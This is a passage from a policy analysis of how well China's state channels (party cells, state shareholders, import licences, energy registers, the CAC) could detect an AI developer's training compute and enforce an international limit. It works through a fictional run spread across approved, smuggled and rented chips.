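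In separate estimates for 74 cities, 33 showed statistically significant under-reporting, with more of it in poorer and more polluted cities. The average rise in reported pollution across these city-level estimates was a little smaller, at about 30%, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results, which held up under different treatments of the weather. Part of the jump may reflect stricter rules rather than an end to cheating. The minimum for a daily average rose from 12 hours of readings to 20, which would have raised the figures of any station that used to miss the dirtiest hours for innocent reasons.

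The study supports both sides of the argument about AI firms, because local officials misled Beijing for years on a subject that mattered to it, but Beijing largely solved the problem within about two years of deciding to. The equivalent for compute would be a meter that sent a cluster's power readings or chip activity logs directly to a ministry. State-owned grid companies already meter large customers. Their data would show that a building draws 150 megawatts, but not which tenant uses the power or whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

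Automated air-quality monitoring worked partly because the government owned the monitors and they were in known places. A computing cluster belongs to a firm, which would control any software that reported on it. Researchers could also measure air quality independently using satellites, but satellites can't detect what a chip is computing. The best records of Nvidia chips abroad may soon be American, since The Straits Times reports that Nvidia plans to require overseas buyers to use software that tracks where its hardware is.

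### Few developers and an attentive centre

Beijing had to supervise hundreds of monitoring stations and a vast number of industrial firms, but it would have far fewer AI developers to watch. Pilz and colleagues list the 25 largest Chinese training runs as of March 2025. These came from about 13 developers, and Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek accounted for 12 of them. The list covers only publicly known runs, but few firms could afford a secret run of that size. *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (October 2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance alone had ordered more than 3 million of one new Nvidia card. A ministry could assign one competent official to each major developer and need only a small team.

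With so few firms, Beijing can also use several channels for each one, though these channels are not independent. If they were, five channels that each had a one-in-four chance of delivering a piece of information would together have about a three-in-four chance of delivering it at least once. But the same managers may serve as party secretary, write the board papers and prepare the answers for a summons, so a firm that wants to hide something can hide it from all the channels at once. Customs records, electricity meters and engineers who talk to outsiders are more valuable because management has less control over them.

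More companies hold chips than develop models. The servers in the loan filings belonged to little-known data-centre operators in places like Wuhu, a city in Anhui. An official who followed only the 13 developers would have missed them. About 30 groups of servers like the one the New York Times found would contain 100,000 chips. Training one model across so many sites would be difficult, but Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models across several campuses.

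Lieberthal and Oksenberg found that the bargaining took place below the top leaders, who can end it early when they care enough about a subject. The premier's meeting with DeepSeek's founder and the travel restrictions on engineers suggest that these leaders care about AI. Their interest alone can improve the flow of information, because a minister who expects a question from a Politburo member will press other agencies for the answer in advance.

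Leaders can also launch a campaign, in which every level of government has to pursue one goal for a time. Bitcoin mining is a close parallel to AI computing because both fill warehouses with chips and use a great deal of electricity. Inner Mongolia and Sichuan had welcomed the miners before Beijing ordered a crackdown in 2021. According to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from almost half in April to about zero in July. By September it was back to around a fifth. Because the Cambridge researchers located miners by their internet addresses, which can be disguised, many miners had probably kept operating in China without being detected.

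The campaign therefore overcame local protection within weeks but left a sizeable hidden industry. Mining can move to small sites, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. That would make a training run harder to hide, but it would only have to stay hidden until the model was finished.

The security services might know things that other ministries do not. According to The Straits Times, American intelligence officials determined that Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore-based data-centre operator Megaspeed, had given information to China's Ministry of State Security. The companies with the nearly 400 servers also had ties to Huang and her family. If the officials are right, the security ministry had a source who could have told it about chips in South-East Asia, where Chinese regulators have no authority, and perhaps about restricted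 chips in China. The newspaper does not specify what Huang passed on, and it may have concerned Nvidia rather than Chinese developers.

An intelligence agency would not publish such knowledge and might not share it with planners either. If it knew how restricted chips were reaching China, it would have reason to tell as few people as possible, because a leak could end the supply. It would be more likely to warn the leadership about a training run that seemed dangerous, if someone had asked it to watch for one. Until recently, its instructions on AI probably focused much more on American laboratories than on Chinese ones.

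## What the channels would reveal about one large training run

Imagine an AI developer in Hangzhou that trains a new model for 60 days, starting on 1 September 2026, on 20,000 chips of the H200 class. The company is fictional, and so are its figures. Each chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the engineers achieve 40% of it:

20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4.15 × 10²⁵ operations

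The developer bought 8,000 of the chips with official approval and keeps them in its own data centre in Inner Mongolia. Another 4,000 came through unofficial dealers and are in a rented hall in Anhui. The developer rents the other 8,000 in Malaysia.

| Chips | Number | Operations in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with approval | 8,000 | 1.66 × 10²⁵ |
| Bought through unofficial dealers | 4,000 | 0.83 × 10²⁵ |
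| Rented abroad | 8,000 | 1.66 × 10²⁵ |
| All | 20,000 | 4.15 × 10²⁵ |

Suppose also that China has promised other countries to keep every training run below 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer passes this limit on the 29th day and finishes at about twice that.

The example simplifies by spreading a single run over three sites in two countries, which would be hard in practice because chips in a training run constantly exchange results. A real developer would more likely do the main training on the 12,000 chips in China. It could use the rented chips for a later stage, in which the model is trained on its own attempts at problems, because that stage is less affected by slow connections. Even if the limit covered only the main training, 12,000 chips running for 60 days would perform 2.49 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed it.

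### What each channel would reveal

Officials would want to know how many chips the developer controls, where they are, what it uses them for, how large the next run will be and when it will start, and what the finished model can do.

The cluster's chief engineer belongs to the firm's party organisation and knows all of this except the last item, which the engineer can guess. Even so, the district party office probably learns very little before the run. Routine reports are mostly about party-building, so the office might hear only that an important model is on the way. After the run, the party secretary would be happy to report the model as an achievement. What members tell party officials in private is much harder to judge.

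A state investor owns 1% of the subsidiary that operates the developer's chatbot. The subsidiary's books show what it pays the parent company to answer users' questions, which is unrelated to the training run. If the state had instead bought 1% of the company that owns the cluster, an accountant could find invoices for the approved chips, totaling about 2.4 billion yuan at 300,000 yuan each. The accountant could also find the rent for the Malaysian chips, about 170 million yuan for the 60 days at 15 yuan per chip-hour. But nobody would look without a reason, and the rent would appear in the books only after the run had started.

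The most informative of the informal channels is a Hangzhou city fund's seat on the parent company's board. Directors would normally see the budget for the new model and the quarter in which the company hoped to release it. If the budget charges all the computing to the project at market price, the total is about 430 million yuan. A director could divide that by 15 yuan per chip-hour to get about 29 million chip-hours for the whole run, without knowing that some of the chips were abroad and others unofficial. The estimate would be half the true figure if a chip-hour really cost 7.5 yuan, and double if it cost 30. Managers can also make the calculation impossible by how they present the budget, for example by leaving out chips the company already owns. The fund's director reports to city officials who want the company to succeed.

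To import its H200s, the developer had to tell central officials how many it needed and why. The officials would know about the 8,000 approved chips before the run, and the import licences and customs records would confirm the number. The stated purpose might be "to train our next model". Officials would learn the size and date of the run only if they asked. They would have to ask separately about the other 12,000 chips.

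The formal registers cover parts of the run at either end. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the Inner Mongolian site draws about 11 megawatts, equivalent to about 12,000 tonnes of standard coal a year. If the developer built the site for this purpose, it would just pass the 10,000-tonne threshold at which the province carries out the energy review. The hall in Anhui uses about half as much, so it falls below the threshold. Chinese energy reviews do not apply in Malaysia.

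After the run, the developer files the model with the CAC, which tests its answers, mostly for forbidden content. The CAC may also ask how much data the developer used. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a run at six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. If the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens, the result is:

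6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This would expose the breach wherever the chips were and however the developer got them. But it relies on the developer to report its data truthfully, and it leaves out the practice stage. Because the CAC asks about data for other reasons, its staff might also never do the multiplication.

| Channel | Probably known before the run | Probably known after the run | How sure one can be |
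|---|---|---|---|
| Party organisation | That a new model is coming | That the model is finished, and roughly how good the firm thinks it is | Fairly sure about routine reports, unsure about private conversations |
| 1% shareholder in the chatbot subsidiary | Nothing | What the subsidiary spends on serving users | Fairly sure, since the stake is in the wrong company |
| City fund with a board seat | The budget, the main use of the chips and the rough date; perhaps the overseas rental | Actual spending and early results | Unsure, because managers decide how much detail to give |
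| Summons and application for H200s | The number of approved chips, their stated use and probably their location | Nothing more, unless officials ask again | Very sure about the number, unsure about the use |
| Formal registers | The Inner Mongolian site and its expected power use | What the model says on forbidden subjects; the amount of training data, if the CAC asks | Fairly sure, though the registers leave out most of the five facts |

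An official with all five sets of records would know before September that the developer had 8,000 new chips, a large computing budget and a model due around the end of the year. But the records are split among a district party office, a state investor, a city fund, several central agencies and a province.

### Counting only the approved chips

The best figure available to a central official is the 8,000 approved chips. If the official also knew how long the run would last and how efficiently the chips would work, they would estimate 1.66 × 10²⁵ operations, 17% below the limit China promised to keep. Every number in the calculation would be correct, but the official would wrongly conclude that the developer was complying, when the run was on course to use twice the limit.

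The official could notice the breach without finding all the missing chips. About 9,650 chips running for 60 days would reach the limit, so finding another 1,650 would be enough. Adding only the hall in Anhui would raise the estimate to 2.49 × 10²⁵, and adding only the Malaysian chips would raise it to 3.32 × 10²⁵.

The estimate also depends on the efficiency the official assumes. At 30% instead of 40%, the 8,000 chips would give 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations. At 50% they would give 2.07 × 10²⁵, and the official would accuse the developer of a breach for the wrong reason. The developer could truthfully reply that its chips were running at 40%. Only the developer's logs could settle the dispute, and they would also record the other 12,000 chips.

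Some part of the state may have seen the unofficial chips arrive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that is about 1.1 million chips, so a batch of 4,000 would be ordinary. Part of the evidence comes from China's own trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, too much for ordinary machines.

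The category also includes ordinary servers, so the figures aren't a count of AI chips. But they suggest that many of these machines pass through Chinese customs with a declared price. The developer's 4,000 chips would fill about 500 servers, and customs might have a record of each one. The importer on the form would probably be a trading company, so an official would still have to trace the servers from the trader to the hall in Anhui, and from there to the developer.

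### The chips abroad

Chinese companies could legally rent top Nvidia chips in South-East Asia until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Beijing knows about the practice, since its commerce ministry threatened to retaliate when Washington restricted it, but it may not know how many chips each company rents.

Learning about a training run from the data centre could be difficult even with the host country's help, because a list of the building's customers might show only an intermediary. The Business Times, in a photo caption, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The developer's records in China would be better, because its finance department has to pay the bill.

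A Reuters report from November 2026, in the same newspaper, suggests how much the rented chips matter. Unnamed sources said Moonshot's major releases could come half as often, or less, without its overseas computing. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, has about 3 trillion parameters and was due in November. One person familiar with the matter said the American restrictions could push it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, although American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed it.

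These firms would hardly expect such delays if they used foreign data centres only for minor work. But the report doesn't show that they train their largest models there. The delays could also arise because a firm that lost its foreign chips might have to move chips in China from training to serving users. The sources may also want to make the restrictions look harmful or effective. Still, a count that left out the overseas chips would clearly miss a large part of what Moonshot can do.

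China's planned export controls might bring some of these chips into a formal register. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft rules would not restrict letting foreigners use a model online, but officials want closer oversight of models deployed on servers abroad. To train in Malaysia, the developer has to send its software and the half-trained model to servers there. If the commerce ministry counted that as an export, the developer would have to tell the ministry about the rented chips before the run. This is only a possibility, because the published explanation deals with finished models.

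### The American rule of 19 November

For years the United States did not treat remote use of a chip as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that position considerably. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for the chips if they provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in China.

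The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it calculates with. For an H200 working with 16-bit numbers, this is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 chips. The developer rents more than ten times as many. Splitting them among eleven small data centres would not keep it below the threshold if it linked the sites for one run, because the rule adds linked data centres together.

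The rule came too late to affect a run that ended in October. A data centre that already served Chinese customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so even a 60-day run that started on 19 December could finish by the deadline. After that, the developer would probably lose its 8,000 chips in Malaysia. The bureau already refuses, by default, to license exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so it is unlikely to grant a licence for so many chips.

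With only its 12,000 chips in China, the developer would need 100 days to train the same model. The run would be easier for Beijing to notice because it would last longer and take place entirely within reach of Chinese inspectors. An official who knew the run took 100 days but counted only the approved chips would calculate 2.76 × 10²⁵ operations and discover the breach.

The developer could also replace the rented chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research, reports that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and answer users' questions from abroad. The developer would then train on chips it had used for its chatbot, and because it would not need to buy any, no import licence would show the change. If it bought 8,000 more chips from unofficial dealers instead, the official's estimate would be 1.66 × 10²⁵ again. American policy may therefore bring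 more training to China, where Beijing can observe it, but it also gives developers a stronger reason to buy chips they would rather not report.

### What the knowledge would be enough for

Officials need little more than a firm's name and a reason to be curious before they can question it. Any of the five channels could provide both, and so could a newspaper. In July 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was planning a model much larger than its last and wanted more advanced Nvidia chips for it. An official who read this could have called Moonshot that day to ask about the plan.

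Stopping a known project requires more information, but not a full count of the chips. Once officials knew the developer's run was under way, they could order the chief executive to end it, and the order would cover the chips in Malaysia because the people who control them work in Hangzhou. Officials might well learn of the run early enough through the board seat. But if the director first heard of it at a quarterly meeting in October, the developer would already have passed the limit. Officials would also want to check that the run had stopped. They could cut the power in Inner Mongolia, and in Anhui if they knew about the hall, but the developer could continue the run on the rented chips at 40% of its former speed.

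A numerical limit is much more demanding, because officials need a reliable total. They would have to find nearly all the chips, know how long each was used for the run, and have a good estimate of their efficiency. An official can be well informed about the firm and still get the total badly wrong, as the figure for the approved chips shows. The informal channels would suffice for a limit only if firms stayed far below it or exceeded it by a very wide margin. They would not reliably distinguish a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations from one of 4 × 10²⁵.

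Chinese managers may be too afraid of the government to lie about a limit the leadership cared about. If the developer were ordered to declare every chip or lose its business, it might well comply. That is a good reason to expect that Beijing could enforce a limit at home, but it depends on the order and the penalty rather than on anything that party organisations or state shareholders already report.

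### Why private knowledge would not convince a foreign government

Even if Beijing did know about all 20,000 chips, stopped the run in time, and told Washington that no Chinese firm had broken the limit, Washington would have little reason to believe it without evidence. A government that had allowed the run, or had never checked, could make the same statement.

Evidence from the informal channels is hard to show to foreigners. Party reports and board papers contain other confidential material, and a foreign official could not tell whether Beijing had handed over all of them. A complete list of chips would also include the 4,000 in Anhui, which could lead American prosecutors to the dealers who supplied them. Beijing would be tempted to leave those chips out, which would make the list false even if the developer had kept to the limit.

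Washington would compare the list with its own records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters of H200s to China to describe how the buyer will screen its customers and guard the chips, and to list remote users in China and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. So the bureau would have a file on the developer's 8,000 approved chips. It would also have one on the 8,000 chips in the Malaysian data centre if the centre applied for a licence under the November rule.

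The Americans could then count 16,000 chips, enough for 3.32 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, while Beijing counted 8,000 and saw no breach. Chinese officials could deny the accusation in good faith, and Washington would probably think they were lying. The American files would not prove a breach, because they show which chips the developer could use but not how it used them. The dispute could still end an agreement that both governments meant to keep.

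Beijing's private knowledge of its firms could indirectly help it earn Washington's trust. If China made detailed declarations and let foreigners check some of them, better information would help Beijing avoid signing false ones. After enough successful checks, Washington might start to trust the unchecked declarations too. That trust would come from the checks, but more of them would fail if Beijing knew little about its firms.

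### Metering, routine reporting and inspection

Beijing would learn the most about the rented chips from routine reporting. It could require every large developer to report each quarter how many chips it controls, including those abroad, and which training runs it plans. Even if the chips are in Malaysia, the company that rents them is in Hangzhou and has to obey Chinese law. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should report as well as developers, which would give officials two figures to compare. Chinese cloud companies would have to comply, though a Malaysian one could refuse. Firms would be more willing to list unofficial chips if they did not have to report where the chips came from.

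Metering is better suited to the hall in Anhui. From a steady draw of 5.6 megawatts for 60 days, officials could tell that a large group of machines was working around the clock, and roughly when the work began. To connect the machines to the developer and its training run, they would also need the operator's list of tenants and a meter that recorded the computing itself. Sastry and colleagues discuss monitoring that would report the type and amount of work without exposing a firm's data or models. Such monitoring would also settle the argument about efficiency. These tools need more research, but the state could already start comparing electricity bills with declared chips.

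Inspection would catch a false report. Two engineers could visit the sites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, count the servers, copy the serial numbers and read the logs. They could not enter the Malaysian data centre without permission, but they could examine the rental contract and the remote logs at the developer's office. The country has only a dozen or so large developers, so surprise visits would not be expensive.

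None of this would satisfy Washington if only Chinese officials saw the results. Foreigners would have to join some inspections, or receive readings that Beijing could not alter. Sastry and colleagues also describe an international register of AI chips, and controls that would require several parties to approve a risky training run before it could start. They warn that such measures could leak strategic and commercial information, which the developer fears. An international register would include the serial numbers of the developer's 4,000 unofficial chips. The developer probably would not enter them unless the two governments first agreed not to prosecute anyone over chips already in China.
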